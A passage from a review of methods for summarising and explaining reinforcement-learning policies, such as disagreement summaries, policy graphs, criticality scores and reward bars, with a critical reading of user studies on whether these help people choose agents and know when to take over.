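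This usually yields far too many disagreements to show, and many are trivial. Two cars may overtake on different sides and be in the same position moments later. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* describes an extreme case: two robots that always do the opposite of each other but alternate between the same two movements will differ at every step and end up in much the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore score a disagreement by where it leads:

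importance = |*V*(last state reached by the leader) − *V*(last state reached by the other)|.

*V* is the sum of the values that both policies assign to a state. The policies may use different scales, so the algorithm first rescales each one's action values to run from 0 to 1. If the leader reaches a state with values of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other policy reaches one with values of 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is the difference between the sums, 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. For the two overtaking cars, the importance is 0.

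The final summary shows five disagreements, with both policies on screen at once. The algorithm leaves out any clip that begins or ends in the same state as another clip, or that shares too many states with one. Viewers can see what each policy does in the same situation, which separate summaries rarely offer. But they see little of what the policies have in common, including any mistakes that both make.

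### Grouping states into a graph

A graph can cover the whole policy by merging similar states. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced abstracted policy graphs, in which each node stands for a group of states and the arrows show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, extended this idea with descriptions in plain English.

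CAPS starts from fewer than 500 recorded time steps. Each record holds the state, the action, the policy's estimate of the state's value and the entropy of its action probabilities. The clustering method trains a decision tree to tell the real records from artificial ones scattered evenly among them, so the tree's branches enclose the regions where real records are dense. A deeper tree gives more and smaller groups. CAPS chooses the depth that minimises

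value error + average entropy of the actions within a group + λ × number of groups.

The value error is large if the graph's arrows predict the wrong future value. The entropy term is large if the policy takes different actions within one group, so a reader can't tell what it will do. The constant λ sets the penalty for a bigger graph.

Users supply simple statements for labeling the groups, such as "the car is moving fast". CAPS attaches a statement to a group if the statement is true for a large enough share of the group's states, and joins statements with "and" or "or" depending on how strongly they go together. It also marks the 10% of groups with the lowest average entropy as critical. In one test task, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. The graph marks the group "high up on the left slope" as critical, and shows that the policy usually stops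 accelerating there and lets the car roll.

For the stockroom, a graph with two groups is enough to show every order correctly:

| Group | Order | Next evening in the low group | Next evening in the high group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0 or 5 units | 10 units | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| High: 10 or 15 units | nothing | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The probabilities are less accurate than the orders. The graph shows a 5/8 chance of moving from the low group to the high one, but this is an average, and the actual chance is 1/4 from an empty shelf and 3/4 from a stock of 5. Averaging can also hide a critical state within a group of routine ones.

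McCalmon and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of about 2,000 time steps at which the graph gives the policy's action. CAPS matched or beat two earlier graph methods on this measure in four of five tasks. However, the measure counts every time step equally, so a graph that is wrong at the 5% of time steps where most is at stake can still score 95%.

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) extends CAPS by labeling each group with its expected future reward and expected future cost of safety violations. A group can then stand out as risky even if its actions look routine.

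### What selection hides

The scores above normally use the policy's own value estimates, and errors in these can hide important states. The faulty stockroom policy that orders nothing when the shelf is empty might value orders of 0, 5 and 10 units there at €300, €299 and €298. The state's best-minus-worst score would then be €2 instead of €31.38. If the other estimates were correct, a two-state summary would show the sensible behaviour with 10 and 5 units on the shelf and omit the fault. Amir and Amir acknowledge that low-quality agents may not identify the states that people consider important. This makes the summaries least reliable for low-quality policies, which most need checking.

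Importance scoring can be much better or much worse than random sampling at showing failures. Suppose again that 5% of states are failures. If they are all among the 10% of states that the policy rates as most critical, they make up half of that group, and ten random draws from it would miss them all about once in a thousand tries. If none of them are in that group, the draws will always miss them.

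Huang and colleagues argue that viewers can also learn from the situations that are not shown. Someone who sees a self-driving car stop for pedestrians at crosswalks, but never for one elsewhere on the road, should be ready to take over when a pedestrian appears away from a crosswalk. Huang and colleagues concede that this demands a lot of viewers, who have to know the task and infer from ten examples which other states the policy treats as critical. A situation may also be missing only because the method chose a more critical state to represent its cluster.

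A partial remedy is to measure importance by simulation. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual scores can miss critical states and flag harmless ones, and that earlier tests mostly ignored the misses. They define true criticality as the expected drop in total reward when random actions replace the policy's own for *n* steps, and estimate it by replaying the simulation many times. For a policy that always takes the best action, true criticality at *n* = 1 equals best minus average, calculated with correct action values, which is €14.23 at the empty shelf.

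The replays are too slow to run while a policy is in use, so Grushin and colleagues measure how a quick score relates to true criticality. They use that relationship to convert the score into a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can probably take before the loss exceeds a set limit. In the Atari game *Beamrider*, 47% of one agent's losses occurred at the moments with the lowest 5% of safety margins. Watching only those moments could therefore help a supervisor catch at most about half of the losses.

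True criticality still uses the policy's own behaviour as its baseline. Once its shelf is empty, the faulty stockroom policy will never sell anything again, so a random order can only help and the true criticality is negative. Someone searching for the highest values would miss this state and would have to look for negative values to find it.

A score can select only from states that came up in the simulated games. A situation that occurs in one game out of a hundred has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 50 simulated games, and one that the simulator cannot produce will never appear. Huber and colleagues describe a complementary approach by Hayes and colleagues, whose system lets users specify a situation and ask what the policy would do in it. The stockroom manager could use such a system to check the empty shelf, but would have to think to ask.

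## Does seeing a policy in other situations help people judge when to rely on it?

A manager who has seen what the stockroom policy orders at several stock levels can use this to decide whether to adopt the policy, when to overrule it, and whether a new version is an improvement. Researchers have tested policy summaries on all three kinds of decision, mostly with games and driving simulators. Seeing well-chosen situations usually helps people pick the better of two policies. There is much less evidence that it helps them learn when to rely on a policy.

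### Early tests with critical states

Huang and colleagues published two early experiments on this question in 2018. They expected people who had seen examples of a policy's critical states to leave it in control in situations similar to ones where it had acted correctly, and to take over in critical situations that those examples had not covered.

The first experiment used Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to hit back a ball. The 72 participants looked at six moments from the game and agreed that the choice of action was critical in only two. Each participant then learned about a policy in one of six ways and said, for the same six moments, whether they would take control from it. Five groups saw sets of critical states. Huang and colleagues invented these sets instead of taking them from trained policies, so that each contained at most one error. The sixth group learned only that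 the policy won 95% of the time.

| Critical states shown | Ratings, compared with the correct set | Taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Correct set | – | almost half took over where the policy had acted correctly |
| One wrong action | lower on all three questions (p < 0.0001) | more often, significantly so at two of the six moments |
| One critical state missing | no reliable drop | slightly more often (p = 0.11) |
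| One harmless state presented as critical | no reliable drop | slightly more often (p = 0.11) |

A visible mistake clearly lowered trust, while a missing or spurious critical state did not reliably do so. The missing state is the harder test because people have to notice something that isn't there. The group tested on this saw a summary with no situation in which the paddle has to move up at once, so they should have taken over at only one of the two critical moments. They showed only a weak tendency to take over more. However, with about twelve people in each group, the experiment could detect only large effects, so it doesn't prove that people overlook such gaps.

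Many people also took control when they didn't need to. Those who knew only the policy's win rate tended to do so more often than those who had seen the correct set. Participants faced no penalty for answering "yes", whereas every intervention carries one in the supervision model of Menkes, Hallak and Amir, so real supervisors might step in less.

The second experiment used two policies that steered a car past slower traffic, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The less trained policy failed in a few simple situations that the other could handle. Sixty people in three groups saw both policies. One group saw ten critical states for each policy, another saw random states, and the third watched a one-minute recording. Everyone then rated the policies and said, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

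People who had seen critical states were more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001), but this difference was not significant in the other two groups. The interaction between display and policy quality was significant (F(2,777) = 5.30, p = 0.005), so the difference in how people treated the two policies depended on what they had seen. Their ratings showed a similar pattern, but the post-hoc tests on the ratings were not significant.

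The 777 in this result comes from counting 840 separate answers (60 people, two policies, seven situations). The test allows for some people being generally quicker to take control than others, but otherwise treats each person's 14 answers as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

Another finding, without this weakness, is that people who had seen critical states were more willing than the other two groups to leave either policy in control (F(2,57) = 5.57, p = 0.006). Some of this may have been overreliance, because the worse policy failed in at least two of the seven critical situations. The tests pool all seven situations, so they can't show whether people took over where the worse policy needed help or trusted it less everywhere.

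The policies also performed similarly overall. The better one crashed once every 700 time steps on average and the worse one once every 640, about 9% more often. Crashes were often unavoidable, because the car could steer but not brake. Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy whose critical states make no sense will fail in situations outside its training, even if it performs well in training, but they leave the question open.

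*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) tests whether people can predict how an agent will perform when it starts from unfamiliar states. It compares showing people random states, the ten most critical states (those with the lowest entropy), and a wide range of starting states found by a separate exploration policy. People who saw the wide range did better than the others on one of two tasks. Critical states from the old conditions may therefore be the wrong ones to show when conditions are about to change.

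### Picking the better of two policies

In Amir and Amir's tests of HIGHLIGHTS, people watched summaries of two Pacman agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. The pairs came from three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. The summaries did not show the score. Each participant judged every pair of agents with every kind of summary.

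| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio for choosing the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips of a game | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |

An odds ratio of 2.38 would raise a 60% chance of choosing correctly to 78%. In the first experiment, the advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained on 400 and 2,000 games. People could see the largest difference in skill even from random clips, and the smallest was hard to see in any summary. With the data from both experiments combined, HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage for all three pairs of agents. The more varied summaries of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further with the two weakest agents (odds ratio 4.2), but made no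 significant difference for the other pairs.

Watching from the start of a game was the worst way to judge an agent, and it was especially misleading for the pair with the largest difference in skill. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent put people off by taking more risks early on. One participant expected that its risky turns would end its game sooner than the other agent's.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

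Asking people to choose an agent with money at stake is a stronger test than asking them to rate their trust. But participants had to pick one of the two agents and could not play themselves, so the experiments test whether people can rank policies, not whether they know when to overrule one.

Policies are harder to rank when both are competent. Amitai and Amir compared two kinds of summary for this task, using 74 people and three agents that played *Frogger*, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The agents scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points on average. One group saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and the other saw summaries of the states in which the two agents disagreed. The second group identified the better agent more often for every pair (p < 0.001 for the two pairs with the best agent, p = 0.018 for the other).

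With separate summaries, people struggled even when one agent scored twice as much as the other. Some thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

In this experiment, the disagreement summaries showed different situations from the HIGHLIGHTS summaries, and they also showed both agents on screen together instead of in two separate videos. Either difference could have helped.

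A second experiment, with 45 people, produced weaker results. The agents drove on a highway and had been trained for different goals, such as driving fast in the right-hand lane or keeping their distance from other cars. Participants judged which agent showed a trait more strongly. The disagreement summaries led to significantly more correct answers for one of the two pairs (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute this mostly to an unlucky HIGHLIGHTS summary, which showed one agent driving only in the bottom lane. On one question about the other pair, people did worse with the disagreement summaries, though not significantly (p = 0.187).

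Neither experiment found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction. As with Pacman, people who chose much better did not feel that they had.

### When people choose the situations themselves

A summary can't cover everything a particular viewer is unsure about, so some researchers let people ask to see the policy in particular situations. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, had 24 people learn how three simulated robots behave. One robot carried out rescues, one moved around a room and one sorted waste. For each robot, participants could see 25 examples of what it does in a given state. Depending on the method, an algorithm chose the examples, the participants set up the situations themselves, or they combined the two. Participants then predicted the robot's action in 20 situations.

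The choice of method had no significant effect on these predictions (p = 0.17), but it did affect how people rated the learning experience (p = 0.049). The largest reported gap was for the waste-sorting robot, where people who combined the two sources predicted 90% of actions correctly, compared with 68% for those who saw only the algorithm's examples. Each figure comes from eight people. The two groups also received examples from different algorithms, so the better result may not be due to the freedom to ask questions. People who chose all the examples themselves did about as well as those who combined the two sources, which suggests they could find informative situations without help.

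The more complex robot wasn't always harder to understand. Many participants quickly understood the waste-sorting robot, which has about 80,000 states, but struggled with the robot that moved around a room, which has only 400. Qian and Unhelkar think participants struggled because this robot did unexpected things, such as driving backwards. A useful summary may therefore need to show where a policy does things people don't expect.

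Correct predictions don't show that people know when to rely on a robot. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people used two kinds of summary of how several agents coordinate their tasks. One kind helped them answer more questions correctly, but the study measured only answers and ratings, so it also doesn't show whether people knew when to rely on the agents.

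Looking for a fault is closer to what a supervisor has to do. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a system that finds clips matching a user's query. In the driving version, the user chooses from menus how a clip should begin and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. For example, the car might start in lane 1 behind another car and end in lane 4. The system translates the query into temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, and searches a library of recorded drives.

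People without training in logic could use the menus. In a first study, 40 participants matched queries with videos or descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for the trigger of a hidden fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. Eight students could enter queries, and five could browse 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. After practicing on a different fault, all the students watched two videos of the hidden fault, suggested triggers, and then checked their suggestions using the queries or clips.

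| | Queries (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first suggestions (0 to 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer (0 to 3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Changed their first suggestion | 6 | 1 |
| Ended with the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |

Amitai and colleagues see a clear advantage for queries, but the scores are weak evidence for it. A student earned 2 points for naming the exact trigger among several suggestions, but the final answer had to be a single trigger, so a score of 2 was no longer possible. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV students had started with 2 points, so their scores could only rise to 3 or fall. The difference in exact final answers (4 of 8 against 1 of 5) could also easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.56).

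The interviews give a better idea of why queries might help. Students who browsed clips couldn't search for the situations that would have disproved their ideas, and three of the five abandoned the correct trigger for one that was too general. They also complained that clips often showed the moments before a crash but not what had triggered it. A student with queries could compare clips of the car above another car in lane 2 with clips of the same position in other lanes. A researcher sat with each student and encouraged them to think aloud, so people working alone might explore less thoroughly.

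Queries can also mislead people by leaving out a policy's failures. One student added a final lane to a query to see whether the car would reach it or crash on the way. The researcher had to explain that the system returns only clips that match the whole query, so failed attempts would not appear. To find out whether a policy can handle a situation, people should specify how the clip begins and leave the ending open.

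Amitai and colleagues suggest that people could start with a HIGHLIGHTS summary and then ask questions about what they have seen. The summary would give people some ideas about what to ask, but Amitai and colleagues have not tested the combination.

### Judging an updated policy

People who have learned when to rely on a policy may have to relearn this after an update. Updates can make a policy worse, even when they are based on the user's own corrections. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how 280 people judge such changes. In each of five rounds, a participant watched an agent collect coloured balls on a board with patches of lava, and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections so far.

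The four groups differed in what they saw next:

- One group saw no demonstration, and the system adopted every update automatically.
- One saw the old and new policies side by side on the same board that they had just corrected.
- One saw them side by side on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- One saw them side by side on the board where their scores differed most.

People in the last three groups then accepted or rejected the update. Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct locally if the chosen policy scored higher on the board with the corrections, and as correct in general if it scored higher on average over the 18 boards.

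| | Same board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates: correct general judgments | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Helpful updates: correct local judgments | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average satisfaction with the explanation | 4.98 | 4.90 |

People who saw the same board thus accepted 58% of the harmful updates. One reason may be that an update chosen to fit corrections on one board is likely to look good on that board. In the group without demonstrations, 74% of updates improved the score on that board, but only 65% improved the average over all boards. Replaying the same board shows whether the corrections worked, which is useful if the agent will face that board again, but it shows little about how the agent will do on other boards.

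The random board also showed both policies side by side, but people who saw it made fewer correct general judgments than people who saw the board with the largest difference (p < 0.0001). This helps to answer the question that Amitai and Amir's experiment left open, since the choice of situation seems to matter in addition to the layout.

The results are less certain than their p-values suggest. Solomon and colleagues report a test statistic of 24,771 for the difference in general judgments between the same board and the board with the largest difference. These groups had 62 and 73 people, so the statistic could not exceed 62 × 73 = 4,526 if each person counted once. The test must have counted each decision separately, even though one person could make five. The groups also didn't judge identical updates, because each choice affected which policies came up next. Still, a gap of 30 percentage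 points on harmful updates is large.

### From better judgments to delegation

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play another game, with a bonus that depended on the score. Those who had seen the boards with the largest differences were most likely to choose the agent. Solomon and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction and so give about half the p-value of a two-sided test.

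| Delegation compared with | One-sided p | Approximate two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Random board | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Same board | 0.068 | 0.14 |
| No demonstration | 0.078 | 0.16 |

The evidence that these demonstrations increase delegation is therefore weak. There is a better sign of appropriate reliance among people who saw them. Those who delegated had higher-scoring agents than those who chose to play themselves (p = 0.006), and no other group showed this difference.

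Even so, delegating is the right choice only if the agent plays better than the person. On average, participants in every group rated their agent as less skilled than themselves, and Solomon and colleagues had designed the task so that people could easily spot the agent's mistakes. The study's measures of delegation don't compare the agent's score with what the same person would have scored without it. Some participants who delegated might have scored higher by playing themselves.

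The groups also delegated to different agents. The final agent's average score was 9.77 with the most revealing boards, 9.02 with random boards and 8.11 without demonstrations. People who had rejected more of the harmful updates had a better agent to delegate to, which may partly explain the higher delegation rate. To that extent, the demonstrations helped people choose better policies rather than judge when to hand over control.

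Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups that saw demonstrations, so they would not have revealed any of this. When asked whether the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, people rated the same board higher than the board with the largest difference (5.06 against 4.55, p = 0.042). A designer who relied on these answers might choose the display with which people accepted most of the harmful updates.

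### Finding a revealing situation without the true score

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had an exact scoring rule. A policy gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. The researchers used this rule both to choose the board and to decide which policy was better. Real systems often lack such a rule, and people may be correcting a policy because nobody has managed to write down what they want from it.

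Where a reliable rule does exist, the system could more simply run both policies on all 18 boards and report their average scores. No group in the experiment received these averages, so it is unknown whether the demonstration works better than reporting them would. A demonstration has a clearer advantage when people care about something the scoring rule leaves out, because they can see it for themselves.

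Amitai and Amir's disagreement summaries don't need the true score, because they rank disagreements by the policies' own value estimates. They worked well for the *Frogger* agents, which had all trained on the same rewards. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, each ready-made policy had trained with different weights for the balls and the lava. If a policy had been rewarded for collecting red balls, its estimates would go up for collecting one, although the participant would lose 2 points. Rankings based on such estimates could hide the changes that matter most to the user. The summaries helped less with the highway agents, which also had different rewards, but participants in that study also had a different task.

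Even with a perfect scoring rule, the largest difference between two policies may also not match the average difference. Suppose an update gains 1 point on each of 17 boards and loses 6 points on an eighteenth. It raises the average score by 11/18, or about 0.6 points, but the board with the largest difference is the one where it loses points. Someone who sees only that board will probably reject a helpful update, while a random board would show an improvement 17 times out of 18.

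Rejecting the update could still be sensible if the loss were a serious accident, because the average would then be a poor measure of what the person wants. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, the most revealing board evidently gave people the right impression often enough to help. This may be because the policies differed in stable preferences, such as how strongly they avoided lava, which would show up on many boards. An update that fixes many common mistakes but introduces a rare one would be harder to judge.

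Solomon and colleagues suggest showing people both the same board and the most revealing one. That could combine the local and general advantages. But in the example with 18 boards, viewers might see one small gain and one large loss without knowing that the gain is 17 times as common.

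## Is an overview of the policy better than a reason for the single action?

A policy summary doesn't explain why a policy acts as it does, and a local explanation covers only one action, so people still have to guess what the policy would do elsewhere. Experiments that compare or combine the two suggest that neither is better in general. Local explanations have helped most when people had to work out what an agent was trying to achieve. Policy summaries have helped people judge agents that run into danger, though the evidence for this is more limited.

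### How to explain a single action

A saliency map shades the parts of an image that most influenced the policy's choice. Saulières distinguishes three ways of making one. Perturbation methods change part of the input and measure how much the network's output changes. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in each pixel. Attention methods work only with networks that give some parts of the image more weight than others, and they display those weights.

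Suppose the stockroom policy also received the outdoor temperature but ignored it. Changing the stock from 5 to 10 units would raise the value of ordering nothing from €312.44 to €323.75, while changing the temperature would have no effect. A saliency map would therefore highlight the stock count, but it would not show whether more stock leads the policy to order more or less.

Reward-decomposition bars are a chart version of the earlier table of sales, deliveries and storage. Designers get them from a neural network by training a separate estimate for each type of reward, and the agent picks the action whose estimates have the highest sum. Designers have to plan for this before training, whereas they can add a saliency map to a finished policy.

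A counterfactual image shows a small change to the situation that would make the policy act differently. In the stockroom example, words are enough to describe such a change. If there had been 10 units on the shelf instead of 5, the policy would have ordered nothing. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Pacman agent that takes a detour to a pill. If a ghost were removed from the image, the agent would take the direct path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost and had not missed the shorter path.

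To make such images, they let the agent play, then sort the frames by the action it chose in each. They train a network to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. The new frame should look real, and a second network, trained to predict the agent's actions, should predict the second group's action from it. Converting the frame back should also restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

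Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, explain an action by the rewards and penalties the agent met in training. A finished policy keeps only its estimates of total future reward, so they train extra models, called influence predictors, while the agent learns. Each predictor covers one source of reward *c*, such as a goal or a flight of stairs, and estimates how strongly that source affects an action:

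*U*_c(*s*, *a*) = |*r*_c| + γ max *U*_c(*s*′, *a*′).

Here *r*_c is the reward from source *c*, and the bars make penalties positive. When a user asks why the agent did not do something else, the system simulates both courses of action and compares the influences along the two paths. It then fills in a sentence template, for example to say that going up leads past the stairs and going down is safer.

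These influences look like reward bars but mean something different. The maximum in the formula assumes that all later actions are chosen to get as much of source *c* as possible, even if *c* is undesirable. In the stockroom, a predictor for delivery charges would estimate the largest bill the manager could run up by ordering as often as possible. After an order of 10 at a stock of 5, this is about €89, while the expected bill under the best policy is only €52.75. Reward bars can mislead in the same way if each estimate assumes that later actions will be the best ones for its own type of reward, rather than the ones the policy would take.

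### Working out what an agent values

The experiments in this part date from 2019 to 2023, so they are earlier results, with small game-playing and driving agents.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four objects. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to friends or itself. One group saw only the game, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. The researchers made the maps by changing whole objects, for example turning an enemy into a friend.

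Afterwards, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both displays scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). But people may not need both, because when the researchers pooled the groups, those who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for a similar advantage from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

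Reward bars also exposed a fault that people could not have seen in the agent's behaviour. The agent predicted penalties for hurting friends even when it attacked enemies. It had learned these estimates during training, when some of its random moves hit friends, and it kept them after the random moves stopped. Only eight people noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) compared reasons with summaries more directly in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their study, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged Pacman agents. The agents had different priorities, and participants had to say which of two rewards had higher priority for each agent, such as the reward for driving fast or the one for staying in the right-hand lane. Half of the groups saw states that HIGHLIGHTS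 selected because the choice of action matters a lot in them, and half saw randomly sampled states. Within each half, one group also saw reward bars.

| Comparison | Driving | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Bars added to random states | better (p = 0.014) | better (p < 0.001) |
| Bars added to HIGHLIGHTS states | better (p = 0.018) | better (p < 0.001) |
| HIGHLIGHTS instead of random states, without bars | no significant difference | better (p = 0.002) |
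| HIGHLIGHTS instead of random states, with bars | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Random states with bars against HIGHLIGHTS without bars | bars better (p = 0.017) | bars better (p < 0.001) |

The reasons helped more than the better choice of situations, even though people who saw the bars had only still images while the others had short videos. But the task favoured the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. When people are asked whether an agent values speed or the right-hand lane, they can almost read the answer off a chart that has a bar for each. The result might have been different if people had been asked which agent crashes less.

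Combining HIGHLIGHTS states with bars may help when an agent's priorities are close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS states with bars identified this preference 55% of the time, compared with 44% for random states with bars, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% for random states alone. However, the margins of error for the 55% and 44% figures overlap widely, and the researchers picked out this case after finding no overall advantage for the combination.

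Adding saliency maps to summaries has worked less well. In a 2020 study, Huber and colleagues added the maps to HIGHLIGHTS videos, and people who saw the maps did not understand the agents better than people who saw the videos alone. According to Huber, Demmler and colleagues, participants earned just 37% of the possible points for understanding. Septon and colleagues suggest two reasons. A map shows what influenced the agent but not how, and viewers have little time to study the shading in a moving video.

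Counterfactual images did better in a study by Huber, Demmler and colleagues. They showed people five important states for each of three Pacman agents and asked which objects mattered most to the agent's strategy. Among the 81 people in the analysis, those who saw only the states scored an average of 0.8 out of 3, those who also saw counterfactual images from an older method scored 1.18, and those who also saw images from the new method scored 1.65. The difference between 0.8 and 1.65 is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

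Uneven exclusions may explain part of this gain. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and dropped those who never looked at the counterfactual images, gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. This left 23 people in the group with the new images and all 30 in the group without counterfactual images. People in the latter group could not be dropped for ignoring the images, so that group may have kept more inattentive participants.

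### Predicting the next action

Knowing what an agent values doesn't always let people predict what it will do. At each decision point, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to predict the agent's target before showing them the explanation for that move. Predictions did not improve over the 14 decision points in any group, and the best display varied from one point to the next.

- At four points, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.
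- At two points, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest. No group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.
- At three points, people with both displays did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to take everything they had seen into account, while simple rules, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", gave the right answer.

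The two displays together also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People who had both ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The same group gave the best descriptions of the agent, so a display can improve general understanding and still hinder quick predictions.

More recent experiments by Alabdulkarim and colleagues had clearer results. In the first, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down around an obstacle on its way to a goal. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but the participants didn't know which. They made a practice prediction, saw an explanation, and then made two predictions that counted, with another explanation in between.

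| What people saw after each prediction | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sentence comparing the two paths | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Average action values of the two paths | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Map of the highest action value on every square | 63% (12 of 19) |
| Only the correct answer | 55% (11 of 20) |

The map is this experiment's closest equivalent to an overview, because it covers every state. Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was significant, so the study does not show that a reason for a single action is better than an overview. The sentences also named the dangerous object, which people with the map had to work out. An overview that labelled the dangers might have done as well.

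The second experiment, with 96 people, used *Crafter*, a simplified version of *Minecraft*. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that nobody could rely on having played it before. Each explanation listed what the agent would have to deal with after its own choice and after the alternative. Correct predictions rose from 41% to 72% among people who saw these explanations, stayed at 28% among those who saw numerical values, and fell from 38% to 34% among those who saw no explanations.

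In both experiments, the sentences had the highest average ratings on every question except the one about trust. Anyone who had measured only trust would have missed the improvement in predictions.

### A policy graph against estimates of risk

In 2025, Shefin and colleagues compared a local explanation, an overview and a combination of both. Their 270 participants watched an agent navigate past obstacles to a goal. The researchers interfered with the agent's actions in the same way in two scenarios. In one, the agent had no protection, which made it unsafe. In the other, it had a safety mechanism.

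For the riskiest moments, the local explanation gave estimates of the future reward and the future cost of safety violations. The overview was a CAPS graph of grouped states. xSRL combined the two by adding the estimates to the graph and, where possible, also marked whether an action served the task or safety.

The study used three safety mechanisms, which made nine conditions with 30 people each. Two of the mechanisms, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, use a separate safety policy that can take over from the main one. The third, SQRL, trains a single policy for both reward and safety. Participants answered three questions about each scenario: what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why it chose that action, and whether it would reach the goal safely.

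| Correct answers | Local estimates | Policy graph | Both (xSRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents | 48.14% | 60.37% | 60.37% |
| Safe agents | 68.88% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

For unsafe agents, adding local estimates to the graph made no difference. For safe agents, it raised the score by 3.7 percentage points (10 more correct answers out of 270). Shefin and colleagues take this as confirmation that the combination works best, but they report no significance tests. A rough test that treats all answers as independent gives p ≈ 0.3 for this gain. The same test gives p ≈ 0.004 for the graph's lead over the local estimates with unsafe agents, so the evidence for the overview's benefit is stronger than the evidence for combining the two.

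One figure in the paper's breakdown by safety mechanism must be wrong:

| Safe agents | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local estimates | 74.44% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Policy graph | 80% | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| Both (xSRL) | 81.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% |

The three figures for the policy graph average 64.5%, not the reported 73.7%. Each figure covers 90 answers (three from each of 30 people), and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives the 40.2% printed for RRL-MF. If the reported average is right, that figure should be 61 out of 90, or 67.8%. The combination of the graph and local estimates would then lead the graph alone by 11 percentage points for RRL-MF, not the 39 that the printed figure implies.

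### Choosing the right agent

Choosing between agents is closer to what people have to do in practice than describing them is. Shefin and colleagues also asked participants which of two agents was safer, one with a safety mechanism and one without.

| Chose the safer agent | Local estimates | Policy graph | Both (xSRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvExRL | 40% | 83.33% | 70% |
| RRL-MF | 93.33% | 90% | 90% |
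| SQRL | 76.67% | 80% | 83.33% |

Across all three mechanisms, 70% of people chose correctly with local estimates, 84% with the graph and 81% with both. Nearly all of the graph's advantage comes from AdvExRL, where people with local estimates did worse than guessing. For the other two mechanisms, people did about equally well with all three displays.

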